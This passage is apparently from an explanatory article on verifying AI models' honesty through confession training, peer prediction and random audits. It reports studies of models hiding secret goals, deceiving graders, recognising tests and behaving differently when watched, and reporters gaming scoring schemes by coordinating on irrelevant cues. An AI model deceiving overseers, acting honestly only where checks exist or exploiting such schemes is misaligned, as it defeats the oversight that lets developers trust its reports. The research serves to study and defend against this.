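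The January work also compared confessions with monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In many of the tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases. Many of these tests checked whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, not whether it had broken a rule, so they were not well suited to confessions. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no chain of thought, which could matter if later models reason in ways that people can't read.

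### Confusion spoils the answer and the report

OpenAI found that wrong confessions came mostly from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about the model's motives but less so about the accuracy of its reports, because a misunderstanding that makes the answer wrong usually makes the confession wrong too.

Suppose the model breaks an instruction on 200 of 1,000 tasks, 150 times knowingly and 50 times because it misunderstood. It confesses to 144 of the deliberate violations and 6 of the others, and never confesses to a violation it didn't commit. It therefore fails to admit 50 violations, 44 of which were misunderstandings. A developer who knows only that 20% of answers and 5% of confessions are wrong, and treats the two as independent, would expect both to be wrong on 1% of tasks, or about 10. But both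 are wrong on 50, because the confessions are wrong only when the model fails to admit a violation.

Asking the model to confess again will not help much if it still misunderstands the instruction, and neither will pooling over tasks if it misreads a rule that applies to all of them. In every thousand tasks, the model that sincerely regards special-case fixes as legitimate would write 150 confessions that are honest but leave out a real shortcut. Confession training rewards confessions that the judge considers honest, so it can't be expected to correct a belief that the judge and the model share.

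An independent replication on a small model, Qwen3-8B, supports the idea that wrong confessions come from confusion. On the same word-count task, the model's confessions also became more honest over 100 training steps, while the share of its texts that met the word counts never rose above 10%. The researcher then asked models of several sizes, without this training, to number every word before confessing. This removed most of the wrong confessions, which suggests that the models hadn't checked their work and weren't hiding their failures.

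The replication differs from OpenAI's experiment in two important ways. The prompt told the model to print a word count after each sentence, so the model did not discover that trick during training. And a program that counted the words scored the confessions, so the replication did not test whether a weak judge is enough. The researcher also added instructions to pressure the trained model. Confessions stayed honest when the instructions said that the reviewer liked confident answers, or that failed answers would count against the model. When the instructions told it to claim full compliance whatever the truth, it confessed honestly in only about 3% of the cases where it had failed.

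### Honesty that carries over to other tasks

Correlation between tasks, which has mostly been a problem for the developer so far, could also help. If a model's false reports have a common cause, correcting that cause on a few tasks could improve the reports on all of them. The developer would have to remove dishonesty from one kind of task at a time if it arose independently on each.

The clearest example is self-report fine-tuning, which Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested on GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans*. Their training data consisted of 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions, each answered once correctly and once falsely. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. None of the conversations mentioned secret objectives.

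Li and colleagues then gave the model a hidden goal alongside its ordinary task and told it to keep the goal confidential. In one test, the model had to arrange travel for conference visitors while secretly booking only American Airlines flights, even though they were far more expensive. In another, it secretly shared the user's location with an outsider. Some of these tasks ran for up to 150 turns. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had a hidden goal.

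The ordinary model always denied having a hidden goal, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and confessed in at most 1% of the runs where it had none. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals the questions uncovered with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Interrogators recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of each goal from the fine-tuned model, and none from the ordinary one. Questions about whether the model had done anything harmful worked less well, perhaps because some of the goals weren't obviously harmful.

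A further experiment separated honesty from truthfulness, using hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to correctly call that answer false mostly eliminated the improvement on hidden goals. Training it to call the answer true, as it evidently believed, restored much of the improvement. The model seems to have learned to report what it believed, and that habit carried over to other tasks. By the same reasoning, a judge that corrects a model's sincere mistakes may teach it facts without making it more honest.

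Fine-tuning also made the model less obedient to developers' instructions when they conflicted with a user's, with compliance falling from 72% to 61%. Since a developer's instruction told the model to keep the goal secret, disobedience could account for some of the confessions. Li and colleagues think it is unlikely to be the main reason.

Li and colleagues also tried a simpler way to get a confession, in which the interrogator writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret objective is". With Claude Sonnet 4, this recovered every detail of the hidden goals. But when they gave the model an innocent cover story, it repeated the story in 97% to 100% of interrogations, and the share of true details recovered fell by 40% to 48% in three of the four tasks. They score interrogations by repeating them ten times and keeping the details that appear at least half the time, so a cover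 story that the model tells almost every time is kept.

Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar but smaller effect in 2025. Training a model to report honestly on its own deception raised its average honesty from 27% to 52% across five new settings. In three of them, the researchers had trained the model to lie about something unrelated to the honesty data. The improvement therefore extended to lies that the honesty training didn't cover, though the models were still dishonest nearly half the time.

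### Does confession training improve honesty?

One of the Anthropic study's authors questioned whether OpenAI had shown the same thing. In an online exchange with OpenAI's researchers, they argued that training improves honesty only in situations where the model would otherwise have lied. An experiment by Li and colleagues gives some support to this. GPT-4.1 already admitted to false answers that somebody else had written and attributed to it, so training it only on such admissions did little for its honesty about hidden goals. The benefit largely depended on also training the model to give the false answers itself, which made it less willing to admit them and so gave the honesty training something to correct.

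OpenAI's training tasks may have contained little dishonesty to correct. They gave the model no particular reason to lie in its confessions, and even before confession training, the model confessed well when asked. Similarly, in Redwood Research's experience, models usually admit to unfinished work if someone asks directly. But in Ozer and Nti's experiment, where nobody asked for a confession, most reports on cheating did not clearly explain it. Some of the benefit of a confession scheme may therefore come from the request alone.

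The critic at first suspected that the model had only adapted to the judge's idea of a good confession. OpenAI's researchers replied that the judge gave a general score for accuracy during training, but checked for one specific kind of misconduct in the evaluations. The critic accepted this and suggested instead that the trained model was more thorough. One of the researchers thought this might be true but didn't rule out that honesty had improved too. The training judge had tended to give longer confessions higher scores, and a longer confession is more likely to mention any given fault. False confessions had also risen slightly on some evaluations. The researchers had found no deliberate omissions in the untrained model's failures either, so there is little sign that the model was dishonest before training.

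The OpenAI team put more weight on the word-count test, where ordinary training had led the model to deceive its grader without anyone intending it. This experiment lacks a comparison with a model that learned the same trick without confession training. The team expected such a model's confessions to stay at the same level. The critic expected that they might even improve, because in unpublished experiments models had shown no sign of hiding their hacks more often as they learned to hack. If the critic is right, learning the trick caused part of the rise to nearly 100%.

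They also disagreed about the special format. OpenAI hopes that the model will always be honest in a separate output with its own reward, even if it would lie in its ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues had already tried this by marking part of the output as honest-only and training the model to be honest there. It worked no better than training the model to be more honest in general, and the model told the same lies inside the marked section as outside it. The critic still expected someone to get the idea to work. A direct test would be to train one model with the special format and another with an ordinary follow-up question, then compare them in a setting where a model without this training lies.

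### Failures in later tests

Later work has found drawbacks and limits that the first results did not show. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026), in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, tested the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 from *Spilling the Beans* on factual questions that the original model usually got right. The fine-tuned model answered 43% of them wrongly, compared with 9% for the original. *Spilling the Beans* had reported no significant loss on harder benchmarks. The training had improved the model's reports, but teaching it to lie half the time evidently made it less accurate on simple questions.

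Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid this by training the model to admit its own mistakes instead of invented answers it would never have given. The error rate dropped to 11%, but much of the honesty disappeared too. In one test, the model was prompted to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake. After training on invented answers, it confessed 48 percentage points more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. After training on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points, about the same as without any training.

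The cause remains unclear. The obvious explanation is that the model believed its own mistakes, so admitting them did not work as honesty training, but mistakes it made often and mistakes it made only occasionally gave nearly identical results. The experiments also used one model and mostly one training run per condition. The finding matters for OpenAI's scheme, which also trains a model on its own failures. However, that scheme uses reinforcement learning and a much wider range of tasks, so the honesty it teaches may carry over better.

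A different problem affects experiments that first train a model to hide something and then train it to confess, because the second round of training can suppress the behavior the model is meant to confess. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, taught Llama-3.3-70B to follow coded instructions in a prompt and deny having done so. It followed them 81% of the time and confessed in fewer than 1% of cases. After self-report fine-tuning, the confession rate rose to 59%, but the model followed the coded instructions only 8% of the time, so most of its confessions were false. It also confessed on 28% of prompts that contained no coded instruction.

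As few as 500 examples of ordinary chat reduced the hidden behaviour by about as much as honesty training did, so the effect was not specific to honesty training. Basani and colleagues also repeated the test with the Anthropic team's training data and got false confessions on 52% of the prompts that had no instruction. Wang and colleagues used models of this kind but did not report whether the models still followed their hidden instructions after training. Some of the rise from 27% to 52% could therefore be false confessions. Li and colleagues' main result is less open to this doubt, because they gave the hidden goals in the prompt and checked that the model still pursued them about as often as before.

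In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving show that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. So if such a model later gives the true answer, it may have changed its belief instead of becoming more honest. They also built 13 test models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm from the chain of thought. These models would be a better basis for repeating the honesty experiments.

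There is also evidence that dishonesty spreads less readily than work on emergent misalignment might suggest. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had Qwen 2.5 32B guess the sex of blog authors and argue for its guess. They then trained one version of the model on its own arguments for true conclusions and another on its own arguments for false ones. On tests of political censorship, the two versions scored the same for deflecting questions and repeating official positions. Even training on persuasive false arguments that contradicted what the model seemed to know internally had only a weak effect on unrelated tests. A false report that a model treats as an ordinary wrong answer may therefore stay confined to one kind of task, and correcting it there may do little elsewhere.

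Anthropic reported a similar limit in August 2026 for models fine-tuned to detect lies. On types of lies missing from their training data, the fine-tuned models barely outperformed models that were only prompted to detect lies, and larger prompted models often did better. So a developer who trains a model to confess to one kind of shortcut can't assume that it will confess to others. If training covers only shortcuts that a judge can verify, a high average confession rate is weak evidence about whether the model will confess to shortcuts the judge can't verify.

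## Paying for agreement between reports

Confession training needs a judge that can verify an admission. When nobody can verify the reports, a developer can use peer prediction, a family of methods that reward a report for how well it matches or predicts another report on the same task. In the coding example, the developer could have two models read the log of each task, ask both whether it contains a shortcut, and score each answer against the other. The hope is that the truth is the only common influence on the answers of two reporters who haven't conferred. This is premise 3 applied to errors by different reporters on one task instead of errors on different tasks.

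### One task, two reporters

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published the basic scheme in 2005. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) illustrates it with a customer, Alice, who hires a plumber. Good plumbers do good work 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time, and Alice thinks hers has an 80% chance of being good. She puts the chance that another customer would get good work from the same plumber at 87% if her own job turns out well and 39% if it turns out badly.

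A review site pays Alice only if her review matches another customer's. A matching positive review earns $1.54 and a matching negative one $2.62. If the other customer is honest, then after good work Alice can expect $1.34 from a positive review and $0.34 from a negative one. After bad work, she can expect $0.60 from a positive review and $1.60 from a negative one, so in both cases she can expect to earn $1 more by being honest.

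The scheme has two weaknesses. The site must know all these probabilities to set the payments, and honesty pays a customer best only if the others are honest too. Honest customers earn about $1.40 on average, but if everyone always posts a positive review, each earns $1.54, and if everyone always posts a negative one, each earns $2.62. Jurca and Faltings respond by comparing each review with at least four others and paying more for matching all but one of them than for matching them all, because even excellent services fail occasionally and unanimous reviews are therefore suspicious.

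### Subtracting the agreement that proves nothing

A developer with many tasks has another way to deal with reporters who always give the same answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, pay each reporter

agreement on the same task − agreement expected from reports on different tasks

In the simplest version, a reporter gains a point for matching a partner on a shared task and loses a point if their answers on two unrelated tasks match. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the expected reward is twice the covariance between the two reporters' answers. Reporters are therefore rewarded for answers that vary together from task to task, not for agreeing in general.

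Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their proof relies on several assumptions:

- The truth is yes or no, and a reporter who makes an effort is right more than half the time.
- Given the truth about a task, one reporter's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely.
- The tasks used for the subtraction are separate, and their answers are independent.
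- Reporters can't tell tasks apart before working on them, so they have no reason to treat some differently.
- A reporter who makes no effort answers as if by tossing a coin, with no connection to the task or to the partner's answer.
- Reporters don't know who their partners are and can't collude.

### Three pairs of reporters

Suppose half the tasks contain a shortcut. The table shows the expected reward per task for three pairs of reporters.

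| Pair | Agreement on the same task | Agreement on different tasks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, each right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always answer "fine" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Both follow an irrelevant cue | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The honest reporters agree on a task when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The pair that always answers "fine" agrees as often on different tasks as on the same task, so its constant slant earns nothing.

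The third pair answers "shortcut" whenever the log has an even number of lines. This rule is unrelated to the truth, but both reporters can follow it, and it splits the tasks evenly. They earn 0.5 per task, which is the highest reward possible here and the same as two infallible reporters would get.

Between these extremes, honest reporters earn more if they make the same mistakes. For two reporters who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes leave the answers evenly split, the expected reward is

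0.18 + 0.32 × correlation between their mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of its ten AI judges. With that correlation, the reward would be about 0.25 instead of 0.18. The subtraction removes the slant B, which is the same on every task, but the scheme rewards any task-specific error that the two reporters share.

The unreported special-case fixes fall into this second category. Suppose there are 200 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, and 150 of them are special-case fixes. Two reporters who recognise and report all 200 each earn 0.32 per task, but if neither ever reports the special-case fixes, each earns only 0.095. The scheme pays more for full honesty, but a reporter who switches to it alone, while the partner still reports only 50, earns less, at 0.08. This is because reporting a shortcut raises a reporter's expected payment only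 on tasks where the partner is more likely to report one than it is on average. Reporting special-case fixes therefore becomes worthwhile only once the partner reports more than about 6% of them, so two models that have both learned never to mention such fixes would have no incentive to start.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that irrelevant cues are a problem for every scheme that uses only the reports and works without information about how the reporters' observations are distributed. For any such scheme, there are situations in which reporting the truth is not the best-paid equilibrium. In their main example, students grade one another's essays and can see the length and formatting at a glance. If careful reading takes effort and glancing doesn't, there are also situations under any such scheme in which every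 reporter would be better off following the cue.

Of any two kinds of observation that the scheme can get people to report honestly, one, X, pays at least as much as the other, Y. If X is the cue and Y is the careful judgement, reporting the cue pays at least as much as reporting the judgement, because payments depend only on the reports. Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid this result by assuming that the truth is the only thing reporters can coordinate on.

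They also show that a few trusted reporters can help. If there is any chance that a reporter's partner always answers honestly and is usually right, tossing coins is no longer an equilibrium. Following a cue is much harder to eliminate because it pays so well. In the example above, a reporter who answers honestly instead earns 0.18 when the partner is trusted and nothing otherwise, while one who follows the cue earns 0.5 when the partner also follows it. Switching to honesty earns more only if more than about 74% of partners are trusted.

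### Peer prediction with language models

Two language models rarely give the same long answer word for word, so Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward prediction instead of matching. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. One is the source, whose answer earns the score, and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is, both with and without seeing the source's. The source's score is

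log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The participants take turns in the two roles. An honest, informed answer should help the expert predict what the others will write, sometimes including their mistakes. The expert only assigns probabilities to text, so it doesn't need to know the right answer.

The researchers drew on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and used the correct answers only to measure results. They fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

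Peer prediction worked better when the experts were weak. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of an ordinary judge, the judge's verdicts were worse than guessing, but peer prediction still worked when the models were more than a hundred times the size of the experts. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert depends on the source's answer far more than an expert that can solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer damages the weak expert's predictions more and gets a lower score. The same pattern appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

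With stronger experts, correct answers tended to score slightly lower than incorrect ones. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be small, and that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy by subject is 0.50. This explains why the numbers are low but not why some are negative. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

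The method's success also depends on how many participants are deceptive. In the training experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B supplied the answers, and the researchers told only one to deceive. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three. With a much smaller expert, of 0.36 billion parameters, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

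This is a serious limit for a developer whose participants are all copies of the model in training. If training has given that model a slant, every copy has it, so there is no honest majority for the score to favour. The developer would have to add participants from elsewhere that don't share the slant.

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about the scheme. If all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is, then honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any participant more. If their starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, provided there are many participants and experts and their beliefs are drawn independently from one distribution with limited variation. The researchers acknowledge that the theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone, not collusion.

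The theorems also assume that each participant has just one private answer, which it can report or distort. They don't cover a participant that can also see an irrelevant cue, as in the argument by Gao and colleagues. And "honest" here means reporting that private answer, so participants who all sincerely share a mistake would still be reporting honestly.

### When models agree and are wrong

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) examines sincere shared mistakes. The researchers asked five open models, all since superseded, yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings. The researchers combined the answers in several ways, such as taking a majority vote or giving more weight to confident answers. No method consistently improved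 on a single answer, even with 25 times as much computation.

The clearest case is a set of 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. At the higher randomness setting, the models' individual answers were right 10% to 28% of the time, and majority votes over each model's own answers were right 9% to 29% of the time. A coin toss would be right half the time. The sample is small, and the benchmark's makers chose questions that leading models got wrong, so these scores are weak evidence about ordinary questions. But they show that repetition can't correct a model that reliably prefers the wrong answer. On BoolQ, a set of easier reading questions, majority voting raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% but changed the other four models' accuracy by about two points or less.

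One of the methods, the "surprisingly popular" rule, is closely related to peer prediction. People give an answer and predict how others will answer, and the rule picks whichever answer is more popular than they predicted. Suppose 80% of people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and that on average people expect 92% to think so. The correct answer, "no", is then more popular than expected (20% rather than 8%), because the people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most others don't. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that this rule helped considerably on the expert questions but lowered accuracy on BoolQ. The rule needs an informed minority that can predict everyone else's mistake, and the models did not reliably include one.

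The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at judging what was true, and their stated confidence tracked agreement almost as closely as it tracked accuracy. This matters for peer prediction, which most directly rewards anticipating other reports. In another test, the researchers gave different models random strings and asked for random-looking outputs. The outputs were correlated even though there was no right answer. Models may therefore respond alike to irrelevant features of a task without coordinating, as the third pair of reporters did.

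Using models from several companies may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that errors were even more strongly correlated among the accurate frontier judges it tested, including judges from different providers. In up to 28% of its comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to agreement. It reports that the most common answer among independently trained models can be a better guide on reasoning problems than a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. Its theory predicts that this depends on how uncorrelated the models' errors are. The two findings are compatible because a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so mistaken models may give different ones. The developer is asking a yes-or-no question,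 whether a task contains a shortcut, and any two models that get it wrong necessarily agree.

*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (ICML 2026), the final version of the polling study, suggests that agreement could still be a warning sign. If models can predict a consensus on a question where they tend to share misconceptions, the developer can ask a person to review the question or look up the evidence.

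### Correlation that makes honesty possible

Bergemann and colleagues' scheme depends on correlation between agents. They consider several AI agents, each with a type that covers its preferences, abilities and beliefs about the others. If no two types of an agent have the same beliefs about the other agents, a designer who can offer unlimited rewards can make it an equilibrium for all the agents to report their types honestly and take whatever feasible actions the designer wants.

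Their worked example has two agents and two types, H and L. Half the time both agents are H. Otherwise one is H and the other is L, with either equally likely to be the L. An H agent therefore thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, while an L agent is certain of it. The designer treats each report as a prediction about the other agent's report and scores it by

2 × probability given to the other agent's actual report − sum of the squared probabilities

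This gives the following scores.

| Report | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an H agent expects a score of 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. An L agent expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Both types expect 2/9 more from honesty, and the designer can multiply the scores until this difference outweighs anything the agents could gain by lying. The rest of the reward cancels each agent's own preference about what to do and heavily penalises any action the designer doesn't want.

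A reward for matching reports would fail here because an L agent knows the other agent will report H, so it would report H too. Bergemann and colleagues instead reward the correct prediction, which for an L agent is that the two reports will differ.

Scoring one agent's report against another's works only if the agents' types are correlated. If the types were independent, an H agent and an L agent would have the same beliefs about the other agent, so no score based on the other's report could separate them. The same problem can arise when two models review a coding log. If the second reviewer never notices special-case fixes, its answer does not depend on whether the first reviewer has found one, so comparing the two reports gives the first reviewer no incentive to mention the fix.

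This doesn't contradict the polling study, which found correlated mistakes. Peer prediction needs the reporters' observations to be correlated because they reflect the same truth, as when two reviewers notice the same shortcut. If models share a misconception, they will all give the same false answer, even under a scheme that makes each one report its honest belief.

The result is also consistent with the theorem by Gao and colleagues, which concerns schemes that must work without information about how the reporters' observations are related. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows exactly what each type believes about the others. They point out that Qiu and colleagues do without this knowledge by using the expert's estimated probabilities. No developer reliably knows what a language model believes about other models in each situation, so for now the result mainly shows what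 a developer could achieve with that knowledge.

Bergemann and colleagues also show only that honesty is an equilibrium, and leave schemes that rule out other equilibria to future work. In their example, there is also an equilibrium in which the reports contain no information, because one agent always reports L and the other always reports H, whatever their types. Switching would lower the first agent's score from 1 to 7/9 and the second's from 1/9 to −1.

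A developer who doesn't know the reporters' beliefs has only their reports, and can't learn where the agreement comes from by collecting more reports. Under the multi-task scheme, with shortcuts on half the tasks, an average reward of 0.25 could come from reporters who are right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, or from reporters who are right 80% of the time and whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.21. An average of 0.5 could mean that both reporters are always right, or that both are counting lines.

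## Checking a sample of reports, and weighing evidence that shares its errors

A developer has to read some of the logs, though not necessarily many, to tell honest reporters from line counters. An audit checks a report against the truth rather than against another report, so it can measure a model's shared error with a modest number of randomly chosen tasks, no matter how strongly the errors are correlated across tasks.

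### A hundred random checks

B is fixed once training has ended, so the developer can estimate it by drawing tasks at random, comparing each report with what happened, and averaging the errors. Because the draw is random, the errors in the sample vary independently around B, and the standard error of their average is

standard deviation of a single error / √(number of audits)

Premise 3 treated independence as a property of the model's errors. Here the developer creates it by drawing lots.

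The model that never reports its special-case fixes takes 200 shortcuts per thousand tasks, and 150 of them are such fixes. Auditing a hundred tasks would uncover about 15 false denials and put B at about −0.15, with a standard error of 0.036. Adding 150 to the 50 shortcuts the model reports per thousand tasks gives the correct figure of 200, give or take 36. Ignoring the reports and counting the shortcuts in the audited tasks would also give 200, give or take 40, so this model's reports add little to the audit. If the model instead gave a wrong answer on one task in 50, at random, the corrected count would typically be within 14 of the truth.

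Now suppose the 100 audits find no false reports. If 3% of all reports were false, the chance of 100 clean audits would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. In general, the upper limit after a clean run is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits, so 30 clean audits give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. A few dozen audits would almost certainly expose the model that hides its special-case fixes, but they can't rule out rare failures.

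A developer can make an audit slightly more precise by grouping the reports by confidence and sampling from each group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark on which the model scored 80.54%. When people checked 200 answers and larger groups got proportionally more checks, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points, compared with the 2.8 points that would be typical for a simple random sample of 200. When every group got the same number of checks, the typical error rose to 4.6 points.

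### Four conditions

The calculation depends on four conditions:

- The developer draws the tasks at random from all those that matter.
- The auditor can establish the truth about each one.
- The model can't tell which tasks the developer will audit.
- The auditor doesn't share the model's blind spots.

Developers will be tempted to audit the tasks that are easiest to check, which can understate the rate of false reports. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tasks are routine, with false reports on 1% of them, and the other 100 are long, difficult jobs with false reports on 60%. An audit of routine tasks would suggest a rate of 1%, but the overall rate is 6.9%. Even a random audit can miss false reports on the most consequential tasks. If 2% of reports are false, they could be the reports on the 20 most consequential tasks, and a random sample of 100 has about a 12% chance of including none of those 20.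 The developer can audit all 20 and a random tenth of the rest, as long as each audited task from the rest counts ten times in the average.

The guarantee is weaker if the auditor can't always tell whether a report is true. If the auditor notices only half of the false reports, 100 clean audits put the upper limit on the rate of false reports at 6% instead of 3%. If the auditor notices one in ten, the limit is 30%. Even experts may disagree about whether some reports are true, such as a claim that an experiment shows a new model to be safe.

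The surest way to keep a model from recognising an audit is to pick tasks at random from its real work after it has filed its reports, because nothing in a task can then reveal that it will be audited. But developers often rely on staged tests, partly because they can't let a model attempt real work where a failure would cause serious harm. Models are fairly good at recognising such tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, a model would pick out the evaluation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model from each major company did best. Suppose a model files false reports on 15% of the tasks it takes to be real and on none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, auditing 100 of them would uncover about 3 false reports,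 compared with 15 if it recognised none.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models changed their compliance by more than 1%, and another in which a model's stated suspicion of a test had little effect on what it did. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites tests for covert misconduct in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being evaluated could increase the misconduct. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it recognises a test, because Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not always verbalise its awareness of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to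 be reliable.

An auditor that shares the model's blind spots is harder to detect. Suppose the auditor is another AI model, and both models classify special-case fixes as legitimate. The auditor finds no false reports in 100 audits, so the developer concludes that the false-report rate is below 3% when it is 15%. Random selection can't help, because the auditor makes the same mistake whichever tasks are selected. The developer can test the auditor by planting reports it knows to be false, but only of kinds it has thought of. It would also have to repeat the test for each new model, since *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on which model's logs it is reading.

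### Honest wherever anyone can check

The hardest case is a model that reports honestly on every task where someone could establish the truth, and falsely on the others. Suppose experts can check 700 of 1,000 tasks. If they audit 100 of those 700 and find no false reports, that puts the false-report rate for the 700 below 3%, but the rate for the other 300 could still be anywhere from zero to 100%. The rate over all 1,000 tasks could therefore be as high as about 32%. Auditing all 700 and finding no false reports would lower that limit only to 30%.

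The model could behave this way without plotting anything, because the impossibility theorems for fallible graders imply that training on checkable tasks can't distinguish it from an honest model. If the 300 tasks are expensive but possible to check, the developer can pay experts to spend a week on each of 30 chosen at random. Finding no dishonest reports in that sample would limit the rate across all 300 to about 10%. If nobody can check the tasks, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as an understanding of how honesty learned on one kind of task carries over to another.

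A model can follow this policy only if it can tell which tasks are checkable. Economists have studied what a developer gains by keeping an AI uncertain about that.

### An AI that cannot tell tests from real tasks

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) consider an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. On each task, it takes a good action or a bad one. In real use, the developer gains G from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. A misaligned AI gains R from a bad action and loses 1 from a good one. Actions in tests have no direct payoff for anyone, and an AI that the developer never deploys gets zero. The developer's only sanction is to refuse to deploy the AI.

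A misaligned AI that recognises tests will pass them all and then do as it likes. But suppose it has no memory of earlier tasks and can't distinguish tests from each other or from the real task. It then has to behave the same way everywhere, taking the good action with some probability p. If the developer runs N tests and deploys the AI only after a perfect record, a misaligned AI can expect

p^N × [(1 − p)R − p]

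If a misaligned AI always behaves badly, the developer never deploys it. If it always behaves well, the developer deploys it, but it then does something it dislikes. Its best choice over N tests is to behave well with probability p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). With R = 9, it passes all of ten tests 13% of the time and all of 100 tests about once in 100,000 attempts, whereas an aligned AI always passes. The evidence accumulates this quickly because an AI without memory can't coordinate its choices across tests, so each test is a separate draw.

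If good work is valuable enough (G > 1/R), the developer can do better than just screening out misaligned AIs. When R = 9, it can run many tests and require good actions in slightly under 90% of them. A misaligned AI will meet that standard, and because it can't identify the real task, it will behave well on that task about 90% of the time too. Unlike screening, this works only if the developer commits to the standard in advance.

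Screening still works if the AI sees clues about whether a task is real, even quite accurate ones, provided that every clue also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. A misaligned AI has to misbehave after some clue for deployment to be worthwhile to it, and with enough tests that clue will eventually appear in one. But this may take a very large number of tests. An AI that misbehaves only after a clue found in one test in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. If a clue appears only in real use, the result no longer applies. This is true of the model that is honest wherever anyone can check, because its clue is the difficulty of the task itself. The theory also assumes that the developer recognises every bad action in a test, which requires an auditor who can always establish the truth.

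If an AI remembers its earlier tasks, the developer can keep it unsure whether the next one is a test by randomising the number of tests. This works only if the developer commits to sometimes deploying the AI before the tests have revealed much. Without that commitment, a misaligned AI will behave well until the last possible task, which it knows must be real. Its perfect record then gives the developer no evidence of alignment, so the developer will deploy the AI only if they trusted it enough before testing.

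### Punishing false reports when audits are costly

During training, a developer has another sanction, because it can penalise the false reports that it finds. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, borrow from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modelled crime as a comparison between the gain from an offence and the expected punishment. For a false report, the comparison is

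chance of an audit × penalty if caught > gain from the false report

If a model gains 1 point from a false report and loses 10 if it is caught, honest reporting gives it a higher expected score once the chance of an audit exceeds 10%.

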